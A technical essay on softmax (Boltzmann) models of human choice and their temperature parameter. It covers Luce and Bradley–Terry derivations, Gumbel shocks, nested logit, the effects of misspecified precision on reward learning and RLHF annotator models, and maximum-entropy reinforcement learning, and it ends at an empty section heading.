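Pitis gets the exponential by strengthening the axiom: the odds between two options must depend only on the difference between their values, and the better option must be more likely. Write ψ(d) for the odds when the difference is d. If A is better than B by d₁, and B is better than C by d₂, then the odds of A to C are the odds of A to B times the odds of B to C:

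$$\psi(d_1 + d_2) = \psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2)$$

The only increasing functions with this property are ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β > 0. Breitmoser (2021) reaches a similar result in *An axiomatic foundation of conditional logit* for options described by several measurable attributes. He needs four conditions: IIA, that adding the same amount to every value changes nothing, and two more that rule out effects of presentation and context.

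In these derivations, β is a constant that sets how fast the odds grow with the difference in value. The axioms don't explain why the person ever picks the worse option, and as Pitis points out, no set of axioms of this kind determines β.

### Pairs of options and the Bradley–Terry model

The equation for ψ needs three options. With only two on the menu there is no third to add or remove, so IIA holds automatically, and any increasing curve that relates the difference in value to the odds will satisfy Pitis's conditions. Using the softmax anyway gives the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons:

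$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))\right)}$$

Engineers usually use this formula to fit a reward model, which scores a language model's answers, to human comparisons of two answers. The formula's exponential form is an assumption in this setting, where they use it most.

Overlapping pairs do provide a test of Bradley–Terry. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1 for each pair, so Bradley–Terry gives odds of 16 to 1 that they prefer A to C, or 94.1%. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 model, which uses a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, gives 95.4%. A threshold model that the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969 gives 92.0%. It would take more than a thousand comparisons of A with C to reliably tell Bradley–Terry from Thurstone's model. Yellott reports that all three models fit Dawkins's pair-comparison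 data very well.

The differences are larger when someone infers reward gaps from the percentages. The gap behind a 99% preference is 3.3 times as big as the gap behind an 80% preference under Bradley–Terry, 2.8 times as big under Thurstone's model and 4.3 times as big under Dawkins's. A system that maximises a learned reward will treat those gaps as real quantities, although data that fit all three curves can't be used to tell which is right.

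### Hidden influences on each choice

Thurstone's idea also leads to an explanation of the noise. Each option has a fixed value plus a random shock that changes from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever total is largest. McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, applies the same mathematics to people choosing a home, with a different account of the shocks. The buyer knows exactly what she wants and always chooses the best home. The economist sees only some of her reasons, such as price and distance to work, and the shock stands for all the rest. The probability of option i is

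$$P(i) = \text{Prob}\left(V_i + \varepsilon_i > V_j + \varepsilon_j \text{ for every other } j\right)$$

where V is the part of the value that the economist can calculate and ε is the hidden part.

The softmax follows if the shocks are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell shape with a long tail to the right. Statisticians know it as one of the forms that the largest of many random numbers can take. With β as its scale parameter, the distribution is

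$$\text{Prob}(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp\left(-e^{-\beta x}\right)$$

The proof, which Yellott credits to Holman and Marley, treats the choice as a race. When β = 1, each shock can be written as ε = −ln Y, where Y is a random waiting time of the kind that describes radioactive decay. Option i has the largest total V_i − ln Y_i exactly when it has the smallest ratio Y_i/exp(V_i). This ratio is itself the waiting time for an event that happens at the rate exp(V_i), so the person picks the option whose event happens first. The probability that an option's event happens first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which is the softmax.

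Yellott proved that, among independent shocks with a common distribution, only the Gumbel gives Luce's axiom when people choose from both pairs and triples. With pairs alone, other distributions do too. He also showed that only the Gumbel meets a simpler condition, that choice probabilities stay the same when every option is replaced by k identical copies. This seems reasonable: if someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk is instead offered k identical servings of each, their chance of ending up with coffee should not change. Gumbel shocks meet the condition because the largest of k shocks has the same distribution as a single one, shifted up by the same amount for every drink. With normal shocks, the largest of k varies less as k grows, so the person chooses their favourite drink more often.

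In this account, a larger β means smaller hidden influences. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a chapter in a reference work on travel forecasting, uses μ for β and gives the variance of these influences as π²/(6μ²), so their standard deviation is 1.28/β. In the commuter example, β = 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 2.6, which is larger than the gap between train and coach for a hurried person.

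A low β is then not a sign of irrationality. The commuter may take the coach on Tuesday because a friend is on it. An observer who learned this could predict the commuter's choices better, so the fitted β would rise even though the commuter had not changed. A fitted β may also describe a group without describing anyone in it. If 88% of commuters always take the train and 12% always take the coach, the pooled data look like the choices of one person with log-odds of about 2 in favour of the train. Only repeated choices by the same people would show that each person always chooses the same way.

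### A person who settles for good enough

Jeon and colleagues start from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice": they look for an option that is good enough and stop there. They turn this into a condition on averages. The person's expected reward falls short of the best available reward by some amount ε (no longer a shock):

$$\sum_{c} P(c)\, r(c) = \max_{c}\, r(c) - \varepsilon$$

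Many probability distributions meet this condition. Jeon and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which is a softmax, because it adds no further assumptions about the person. A larger shortfall means a lower β. For options with rewards 2, 1 and 0, an average shortfall of 0.149 gives β = 2, a shortfall of 0.425 gives β = 1, and a shortfall of 1, the average from picking at random, gives β = 0. Someone who does worse than random has a negative β.

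The entropy in this derivation represents the uncertainty of an observer who is trying not to assume too much. The derivation doesn't require the person to like variety or to randomise on purpose. But a rule for handling ignorance isn't evidence about how people behave. Of two people with the same average shortfall, one might often settle for second best, while the other might occasionally make a disastrous choice.

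The argument also does not guarantee that β stays the same when the menu changes. For the person with a shortfall of 0.425, the odds of the best option to the worst are 7.4 to 1. If the middle option is removed, leaving only rewards of 2 and 0, the person must pick the better one 79% of the time to keep the same shortfall. The odds are then 3.7 to 1, and β has dropped from 1 to 0.66. A person with a constant shortfall is therefore a softmax chooser on any single menu but violates IIA across menus. With a constant β, the person would obey IIA, but the shortfall would vary from menu to menu.

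Other derivations start from the effort that thinking takes. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) summarises one by Ortega and Braun, in which a person begins indifferent between the options and can use a limited amount of energy to find out which is best. β reflects how much energy is available, so tiredness or time pressure should lower it. They need not lower β in McFadden's account, where the noise comes from factors the economist can't observe.

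### Behaviour over many steps

A journey across a city involves many choices, and the formula applies to it in more than one way. The action-level version uses a softmax at every step. In situation s, the person picks action a with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,b))}$$

where Q*(s, a) is the total reward the person would collect by taking action a now and acting perfectly afterwards. The person makes errors at each junction but values each road as if there would be no more errors.

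Cundy and Filan use a variant that removes this inconsistency by calculating action values under the person's own error-prone policy. On a cliff path, for example, the short route along the edge looks best if all later steps are assumed to be perfect, but someone who expects to stumble now and then would give it a lower value and go round. A technical drawback of the variant is that more than one policy can be consistent with itself, although Cundy and Filan saw no problems from this in practice.

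The path-level version treats a complete path ξ as a single option:

$$P(\xi) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi'))}$$

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced this approach in 2008 for inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues also use it for demonstrations. The probability of a first step is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that begin with it. A street that leads to one excellent route and a street that leads to many good ones can therefore rank differently in the two versions, even with the same rewards and β. The path-level formula is simplest when each action has only one possible result. Otherwise, a path depends on luck as well as decisions, and the formula needs a correction to avoid treating lucky outcomes as choices.

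People may choose among a few familiar methods rather than among single steps or complete paths. Cundy and Filan give the example of someone crossing a city, who considers perhaps a taxi or walking but may never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle. An observer who assumes that she weighed every possible route could wrongly conclude that she enjoys sitting in taxis. Cundy and Filan apply the softmax to these multi-step methods as well as to single actions. In a game where players follow links between Wikipedia articles, their model predicted the players' goals much more accurately than the standard model, which applies the softmax only to single actions.

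### Precision and the scale of reward

Suppose one person chooses between a very good hotel and a very bad one, with a reward gap of 10 and a precision β of 0.2. Another chooses between two very similar hotels, with a gap of 1 and a precision of 2. Both pick the better hotel 88% of the time, because the probability depends only on the product of precision and gap, which is 2 in both cases. Observing more choices of the same kind improves the estimate of this product but doesn't reveal either factor, so β and the scale of reward are not separately identifiable.

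This is consistent with the commuter example, where β made a large difference only because each candidate had a fixed gap between train and coach. If the observer had also allowed for a very hurried commuter, with a gap of 8, that commuter at β = 0.5 would have taken the train as often as the ordinary hurried one at β = 2.

Economists have dealt with the same problem for decades, calling it the problem of the scale parameter. They usually set the scale to 1, as Bierlaire explains in *Derivation of the logit model*, and estimate everything else in the resulting units. He warns that the scale still exists even when the data can't identify it, and that this matters when someone applies the model in a new context. Suppose a study of commuters in one city finds coefficients of −0.10 per minute of travel and −0.50 per pound of fare, while a study in another city finds −0.05 and −0.25. Commuters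 in the first city may care twice as much about both, or they may equally well care the same amount, with the first study leaving out less of what drives their choices. The scale doesn't affect the ratio of the coefficients because it cancels, so a minute is worth 20 pence in both cities.

To separate precision from reward, an observer needs information beyond the choices themselves. One source is an assumption about the units of reward. For example, an observer might assume that the reward of a bet equals its expected payoff in pounds. If people then pick the better of two bets 73% of the time when the expected payoffs differ by £1, their precision is 1 per pound. This estimate depends on the assumption, which fails for people who dislike risk.

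A second approach observes the same values under different conditions. Jeon and colleagues give each type of feedback its own precision but link them all to one reward function. Suppose a person picks the better of two answers 88% of the time when given a minute and 73% of the time when rushed. The log-odds fall from 2 to 1, so if the person's values are the same in both cases, rushing halves the precision. This gives the ratio of the two precisions but still not the size of either. The assumption of constant values can also fail. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, cautions that people may value options differently in a survey, where the choice is hypothetical, than in a shop.

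The third way is a convention. In their experiments, Jeon and colleagues consider only reward functions whose weights form a vector of length one, which removes the freedom to rescale. Researchers can then compare precisions within the study, but the unit depends on their choice of features and doesn't measure how strongly a person feels. An analyst could instead assume that everyone has the same precision and treat all differences as differences in value, and the model would fit the choices equally well.

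### Red bus and blue bus

The best-known objection to the softmax as a model of choice concerns options that resemble each other. Pitis traces it to a 1960 critique by the economist Gerard Debreu. Suppose commuters split evenly between driving and taking a blue bus, and the company then adds a red bus on the same route, identical except for its color. Common sense suggests that half the commuters would still drive and the rest would split between the two buses. But independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) keeps the odds of car to blue bus at 1 to 1. Because the two buses are equally attractive, the softmax predicts that each of the three options gets a third of the commuters, so the share who drive falls from a half to a third.

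In Betancourt's general case, the odds of car to bus start at k to 1, and adding a second bus lowers the car's share from k/(k + 1) to k/(k + 2). A car with 75% of commuters would drop to 60%. The objection applies when the second bus offers nothing new. Betancourt adds that some loss would be reasonable if it shortened the wait or provided more seats.

In Pitis's text version, a language model has 11 candidate answers of equal value, of which ten are paraphrases of each other and one differs in substance. The softmax gives the paraphrases 91% of the probability in total and the distinct answer 9%, at any β, because all the values are equal. If the distinct answer were better than the others by a gap d, βd would have to exceed ln 10, about 2.3, before that answer became more likely than the ten paraphrases together. The path-level model has the same weakness, because it treats each of the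 countless slight variants of a walk across a park as a separate path.

(Cundy and Filan write that Boltzmann rationality violates IIA. In fact the softmax obeys it at any fixed β, and that obedience is the source of the trouble with the buses.)

The softmax fails here because it needs the hidden shocks to be independent, but a commuter who has some unseen reason to avoid the blue bus, such as a dislike of crowds, has the same reason to avoid the red one. Yellott's drinks cause no difficulty because he duplicates every option equally, whereas the bus example copies only one option.

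McFadden's remedy is the nested logit model, which groups similar options into nests. For the car and the two buses, it gives

$$P(\text{car}) = \frac{e^{V_{\text{car}}}}{e^{V_{\text{car}}} + \left(e^{V_{\text{red}}/(1-\sigma)} + e^{V_{\text{blue}}/(1-\sigma)}\right)^{1-\sigma}}$$

where σ, between 0 and 1, is the similarity of the hidden influences on the two buses. At σ = 0 the formula is the ordinary softmax. As σ approaches 1, two equally good buses count as a single option. The same formula with a nest of ten handles the paraphrases:

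| Similarity σ | Share of the car against two buses | Share of the distinct answer against ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.9 | 48.3% | 44.3% |
| Approaching 1 | 50% | 50% |

Bierlaire's *Nested logit* presents the same idea as two choices, first between car and bus and then between the buses. The value of "bus" in the first choice is the value of one bus plus (ln 2)/μ_b, where μ_b is the precision of the choice between the two buses. A second bus therefore adds 0.69 to the value of going by bus when μ_b = 1, but only 0.07 when μ_b = 10.

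A nested model thus has one precision for choosing between car and bus and a higher one for choosing between a red bus and a blue one. Choice data can determine the ratio of the two precisions, which McFadden uses to estimate similarity, but still cannot determine their common scale.

Giving up IIA means losing two useful shortcuts. Under IIA, an analyst can work out the probabilities for any smaller menu from those for the full one. McFadden also shows that a study of housing needn't list every home in a city, because the home each family chose and a random sample of the others are enough to estimate the values. With nests, estimating from such a sample is no longer valid in general.

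Nested logit also requires someone to decide which options belong in the same nest. That is easy with buses but harder with text, since two answers to a medical question may share most of their words and differ on the dose. Pitis suggests a check that doesn't require nests, which is to add or remove other options and see whether the log-odds between two given options change. He also cites Xu and colleagues, who found in 2023 that reward models trained under the Bradley–Terry assumption can misrank answers when one kind of answer has many near-duplicates among the candidates. As far as he knows, nobody has yet developed preference training that uses nested logit.

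## What happens when the assumed human temperature is wrong

Choice data alone can't determine β, so anyone who infers values from choices has to assume β or measure it separately. Many researchers use β = 1 for every person and every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested the effects of this assumption in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They found that overestimating a person's reliability is worse than underestimating it, because it can lead an observer to a confident but wrong conclusion. Underestimating it usually just slows learning.

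### Assuming too little noise is the worse mistake

Suppose someone picks option c although her true reward function r* gives a higher reward to c*. If the observer assumes a precision of β̂, the likelihood of the true reward function is

$$P(c \mid r^*, \hat\beta) = \frac{\exp(\hat\beta\, r^*(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\hat\beta\, r^*(c'))} \le \exp\left(-\hat\beta\,[r^*(c^*) - r^*(c)]\right)$$

The inequality holds because the sum is at least as large as its c* term. The difference in the square brackets is positive, so the bound falls exponentially as β̂ rises. For example, the hurried commuter loses a reward of 2 by taking the coach. If she takes it anyway, the likelihood of her true reward function is 0.269 at an assumed β of 0.5, 0.018 at 2 and 0.00005 at 5, where a single mistake almost rules that function out.

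A low β̂ carries no such danger when the person chooses well. If she picks the best of n options, the likelihood of her true reward function is at least 1/n at any β̂. Ghosal and colleagues make the stronger claim that no other reward function fits her choices better if she never errs. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the softmax, and the claim is false in general. If the hurried commuter always takes the train, a reward function with a gap of 8 fits her choices better than her true one, which has a gap of 2. But both favour the train, so this error would not lead an assistant to book the wrong ticket.

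Suppose the commuter is hurried, with a true β of 0.5, and takes the train on six days out of ten. Two observers consider only whether she is hurried or thrifty. The one who correctly assumes β = 0.5 will be 65% sure that she is hurried, while the one who assumes β = 2 will be 95% sure that she is thrifty. Over many ten-day periods with the same commuter, the first observer would favour the wrong answer 10% of the time and the second 27%.

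With the opposite mistake, where the true β is 2 and the observer assumes 0.5, the commuter would probably take the train on all ten days, and the observer would still be 99.9% sure that she was hurried.

Ghosal and colleagues ran simulations in gridworlds, small maps that an agent crosses one cell at a time. The robot had to work out which cell colours a simulated person liked by choosing among 1,000 candidate reward functions. It learned from demonstrations, from comparisons of two routes, or from when the person stopped it. To fit β, they first collected 20 pieces of feedback under four known reward functions. The robot then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown one. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β worked much better than the default of 1 and nearly as well as the true β. When people were more reliable than the default implied, using the default did little harm.

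In a further test with seven real people, slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations and did not harm what it learned from comparisons, which people found easy. It helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people are too few to estimate how large the gain would be elsewhere.

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) found the same asymmetry with a newer inference method. They simulated people at four levels of precision (β), from random to optimal, and ran the method assuming each value in turn. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. With little data, the method did best when it assumed a β below the true one. Overall, slightly underestimating β reduced performance less than overestimating it.

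Underestimating β can still hurt a robot's performance by leading it to ask the wrong questions. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, demonstrations gave the most information when people were precise, but comparisons gave more when people were noisy. A demonstration is a choice among a huge number of routes, most of which reveal little, so a noisy person often picks an uninformative one. In one test, the simulated people were very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1) and very reliable at comparisons (β = 10). A robot that assumed β = 1 for both undervalued the comparisons, and much of its poor performance came from its choice of questions.

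### Mistakes that unlimited data can repair

With enough data, a wrong β may do no harm. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied what an observer would conclude from unlimited observation of a person under a wrong assumption. They used two standards of success: the weaker requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

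| The observer assumes that the person | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None; even a correct assumption isn't enough |
| Makes Boltzmann choices based on Q* | Any behaviour in which the best actions are the most frequent and every action has some probability | A wrong β only |
| Maximises reward plus α times entropy | A wrong α, and some others that are hard to describe | A wrong α only |

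A wrong β is harmless here because the observer can compensate by rescaling the rewards. Someone who assumes β = 2 when the true value is 0.5 will infer reward gaps a quarter of their true size, but will still rank the rewards correctly.

This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which the observer had little data and a fixed list of candidates. Suppose the hurried commuter has a β of 0.2, so she takes the train on 60% of days. An observer who assumes β = 2 and can infer any reward gap will settle on a gap of 0.2 in favour of the train, which is the right direction but the wrong size. If the same observer can only choose between "hurried" and "thrifty", each with a fixed gap, it will become ever more certain that she is thrifty. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires the observer's model to be able to reproduce the person's behaviour exactly.

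Skalse and Abate also proved that none of the three models reliably tolerates a wrong discount rate, which sets how much less the person values later rewards, or wrong assumptions about what each action leads to. Their standards require an exact match, so they leave open whether a small error in either would do only small damage.

### Errors that lean one way

Under Boltzmann noise, errors that lose more reward are rarer, but the errors otherwise have no pattern. Human errors are often systematic. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people who planned badly in particular ways, such as looking only a few steps ahead or overestimating their luck. They used 20 small random environments, each with 10 situations, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions, then tested the findings in a gridworld and a driving simulator.

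When the observer treated these people as Boltzmann choosers with β = 10, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial belief. In one gridworld case, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond the distance she considers. The observer concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the larger one. More data would not help, because her most frequent action isn't the best one. For the same reason, even the weaker guarantee of Skalse and Abate doesn't apply.

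When the observer had the correct model of the bias, by contrast, every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses had at least one strength at which behaviour was more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. In the driving simulator, for example, there were four possible reward functions, so an observer could learn at most ln 4, or 1.386 nats. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, and the observer learned 0.004 nats. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, and the observer learned 0.696 nats.

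Random noise can also be informative. A perfectly rational person who prefers apples to pears picks the apple every time, whether the reward gap is 1 or 3. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so an observer can infer how strong her preference is from how often she picks the pear. The noise benefits only the observer, since the chooser gets the fruit she likes less more often than a rational person would.

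Some of the damage that Chan and colleagues found may have come from fixing β at 10 rather than from the Boltzmann model itself. Ghosal and colleagues later fitted β to simulated people with similar biases. Compared with a default of 1, fitting reduced the losses for short-sighted people and for those who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not for optimists. Using the correct model of the bias often did far better than fitting β. Fitting β still models a biased person as a noisy one, so the observer becomes more cautious but doesn't learn the direction of the errors. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who knew the type of bias, but not its strength, often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise.

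Errors can also persist over time. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. Most people would predict route A on the fifth day, but if the reward function is known, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B because it treats each day's error as independent of the others.

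Lowering β can't solve this. For any positive β, the probability of choosing the worse of two options is below 50%, so the probability of making the same error on four independent days is below 6.25%. If the person chose a route once and then followed it out of habit, the four days reflect only one error. An observer who counts them as four separate choices will treat the habit as much stronger evidence about her values than it is.

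Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the softmax to whole policies:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta\, J(\pi))$$

where J(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π. Each observed action then changes the probabilities of the policies that the person might be following, so past errors help to predict later ones.

They tested the idea on recordings of real people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other human players, although it could learn only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes. The reward was known throughout, so the experiment did not test whether the new model is also better at inferring people's values.

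### A separate β for each annotator or question

Since 2025, much of the work on wrong values of β has concerned people's comparisons of language-model answers. The annotators who make these comparisons differ in knowledge, attention and taste, but the usual Bradley–Terry model gives them all the same reward function and the same β.

Small differences in noise may not matter much. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a method that uses preferences to correct a faulty reward function. In a simulated gridworld, raising the temperature of the annotators' choices from 1 to 1.1 made no difference, but doubling it worsened the results. Doubling the temperature halves the log-odds, so annotators who label a pair correctly 90% of the time at temperature 1 do so 75% of the time at temperature 2.

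A common remedy is to keep the Bradley–Terry formula but give each annotator j a separate precision, β_j. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes how researchers use such a model both to choose whom to ask and to interpret the answers. The most reliable annotator isn't always the most informative. The statistical information that one comparison gives about a reward gap is β_j² p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the annotator prefers A. For a gap of 1, this is 0.06 at a precision of 0.5, 0.42 at 2 and only 0.005 at 10. At a precision of 10, the annotator almost always picks the better answer, so her choice gives little information about how much better it is.

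Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, learn β and the reward function together, with β depending on information about the annotator, such as age. To make both identifiable, they fix part of the formula for β in advance. They also allow β to be negative, for annotators who tend to choose the worse answer.

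This is risky because Liu and colleagues learn one reward function for everybody. If an annotator likes short answers but her group likes long ones, the model would estimate a low or negative β for her and treat her taste as error. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) reduces this risk by letting the reward score depend on the values behind a judgement. It also gives each group of values its own temperature, learned from the data.

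Annotators also differ in how they use a rating scale. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fitted a slope and an offset for each of 1,394 people who had rated answers from 0 to 100 in PRISM, a public dataset. It pulled each person's values towards the average to avoid overreacting to a few ratings. The typical error in predicting a rating fell from 25.5 points to 23.3. The model still ranked 68.3% of pairs correctly, because stretching or shifting a scale doesn't change the order of the answers.

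Raj's slope doesn't measure choice precision, since someone who uses the whole scale isn't necessarily more consistent than someone who stays near the middle. But his results suggest that annotators' backgrounds may be poor predictors of how they differ. Of the six characteristics he tested, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically reliable link with either the slope or the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in the offset.

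Noise may also depend on the question. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each prompt its own noise scale, but the comparisons identify only the reward gap divided by that scale. If annotators split 60 to 40, the two answers may be almost equally good, or one may be much better but the question is confusing. Distinguishing these cases requires information beyond the comparisons.

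### Lowering β where bias is likely

In May 2026, Horter, Markham and colleagues, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, proposed using a language model as that source. A judge model reads each comparison and estimates the probability D that the annotator's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as clinging to the first number mentioned. The precision for that comparison is then

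$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-k\,(\theta - D))}$$

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In their main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A comparison with D = 0.3 therefore gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05.

Horter and colleagues tested this on CogBias, a set of about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, each with an unbiased and a biased answer. They simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the unbiased one. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model, Mistral-7B.

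| Model | Unbiased answers on CogBias |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 42.4% |
| Trained with a fixed β | about 1.7% |
| Trained with β adjusted for each comparison | 67.6% |

Fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 all did about equally badly. The Bradley–Terry formula explains why. If three labels favour the biased answer and one favours the unbiased answer, the best-fitting reward gap is (ln 3)/β in favour of the biased answer, so changing a shared β alters only the size of the gap. When β varies between labels, the unbiased answer can come out ahead. For example, if β is 0.05 for the three biased labels and 0.95 for the unbiased one, the best fit puts the unbiased answer ahead by about 2.5. The single unbiased label outweighs the three biased ones whenever its β is more than three times theirs.

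The method therefore depends on the judge's accuracy. Compared with a fixed β, it raised the share of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which its accuracy was below 55%. The judge also has to assess the chosen answer. On a smaller dataset, a version based only on whether the situation invited bias did no better than a fixed β.

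These effects are large, but they come from simulated annotators and questions with a known unbiased answer. Where people disagree about what they want, a judge that discounts the majority may be overruling their values rather than correcting their mistakes. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this danger of paternalism, but argue that they intervene only where psychologists have documented that people choose less rationally.

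### Assuming noise is different from adding it

The case for assuming a low β applies to inference and is no reason to make an agent act more randomly. Suppose an assistant has to book a ticket for a commuter and is only 65% sure that she is hurried rather than thrifty. The train is worth 2 more to her if she is hurried, and the coach is worth 1 more if she is thrifty. On average the train is better by 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 × 1, or 0.95, so the assistant should book it every time. Tossing a coin would lose half of that advantage. The robots in the study by Ghosal and colleagues also chose the behaviour with the highest reward under their average belief, however noisy they assumed the person to be.

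Horter and colleagues sampled answers at T = 0.7 while training on CogBias, with a KL weight of 0.04, and kept both settings the same whether β was fixed or varied. The improvement came from interpreting the labels differently, so it gives no reason to sample a language model at a higher temperature. Raising T would have made the model's choice of tokens more random without correcting any mistake about the annotators.

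## The entropy weight in maximum-entropy control

A language model's logits stay the same when a user changes the decoding temperature, and an analyst who estimates a person's choice precision leaves that person's values alone. In maximum-entropy control, the temperature is part of the goal. The objective is the one given earlier, now with a discount factor γ below 1 that gives later steps less weight:

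$$J_\alpha(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(r_t + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right)\right]$$

Changing α therefore changes which policy is best. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 5 for using the lift and 4 for using the stairs. If α = 0, the best policy always uses the lift. If α = 1, always using the lift scores 5, but using it 73% of the time scores 5.31, with 4.73 from reward and 0.58 from entropy.

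### From the objective to the softmax

For a single decision with action values q_a, the task is to maximise the average value plus α times the entropy, with probabilities that sum to one. A Lagrange multiplier μ enforces that condition:

$$L = \sum_a \pi_a q_a - \alpha \sum_a \pi_a \ln \pi_a - \mu\left(\sum_a \pi_a - 1\right)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each π_a to zero gives

$$q_a - \alpha(\ln \pi_a + 1) - \mu = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \ln \pi_a = \frac{q_a}{\alpha} - \left(1 + \frac{\mu}{\alpha}\right)$$

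The bracket is the same for every action, so π_a is proportional to exp(q_a/α), which is the softmax. There is only one maximum because entropy is strictly concave. Putting the softmax back into the objective gives the best achievable score, called the soft value:

$$V = \alpha \ln \sum_a \exp(q_a/\alpha)$$

For the robot, the soft value is V = ln(e⁵ + e⁴) = 5.31. With n actions, the soft value lies between the highest action value and that value plus α ln n. The softmax follows from the objective here, whereas in models of human choice it is an assumption about behaviour.

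### The soft Bellman equation

When one decision leads to another, the value of an action has to include what happens afterwards. The soft Bellman equation does this by using the soft value of the next situation, s′:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \alpha \ln \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$$

The best policy is again a softmax, with Q as the scores. Replacing the second formula with a plain maximum gives the Bellman equation of ordinary reinforcement learning.

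Q(s, a) includes the reward from the current step onwards but the entropy only from the next step, because V(s) includes the entropy of the current choice. An action is therefore worth more if it leads to a situation with many acceptable options. Suppose α = 1, there is no discounting, and one door leads to a room with ten exits worth 3 each, while another leads to a room with a single exit worth 4. The first door has an action value of 3 + ln 10, or 5.30, and the second has a value of 4. An agent that maximized only reward would take the second door.

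In a small problem, a computer can solve the equation by starting with any guess for V and applying the two formulas repeatedly. Each pass reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous value. Soft actor-critic, the robot-control algorithm of Haarnoja and colleagues, approximates this process with neural networks. One network estimates Q, and another moves the policy towards the softmax of those estimates.

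The method can fail if some actions increase the weight of future rewards, as an investment might. Pitis gives an example with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 10 and halves the weight of future rewards, while the risky one gives a reward of −25 and doubles it. An agent that maximises reward always takes the safe action and has a value of 20. A softmax agent sometimes takes the risky action, and if α is above about 2.6, its soft value has no finite solution.

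### A lower α cannot reduce the reward of the best policy

Write R(π) for the expected discounted reward of a policy and H(π) for its expected discounted entropy. Let π₁ be the best policy at a low entropy weight α₁, and π₂ the best at a higher weight α₂. Pitis gives a short proof that R(π₁) is at least R(π₂). Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

$$R(\pi_1) + \alpha_1 H(\pi_1) \ge R(\pi_2) + \alpha_1 H(\pi_2)$$

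$$R(\pi_2) + \alpha_2 H(\pi_2) \ge R(\pi_1) + \alpha_2 H(\pi_1)$$

Adding the two lines and cancelling the rewards leaves (α₂ − α₁)(H(π₂) − H(π₁)) ≥ 0, so π₂ has at least as much entropy as π₁. The first line then gives

$$R(\pi_1) - R(\pi_2) \ge \alpha_1\left(H(\pi_2) - H(\pi_1)\right) \ge 0$$

A lower α therefore can't increase the total entropy either, whereas lowering the decoding temperature of a language model sometimes does.

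A similar comparison limits the reward lost to the entropy bonus. Let π* be the policy with the highest reward. At weight α, the best policy π_α scores at least as well as π*, whose entropy is never negative when the actions are discrete. With |A| actions, the entropy at each step is at most ln |A|, so the discounted total is at most ln |A|/(1 − γ). Hence

$$R(\pi^*) - R(\pi_\alpha) \le \frac{\alpha \ln |A|}{1-\gamma}$$

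With four actions and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 139α. If α is 0.01, the loss can be up to 1.4 units of reward, which may be trivial or severe depending on the scale of the rewards.

### Letting the program set α

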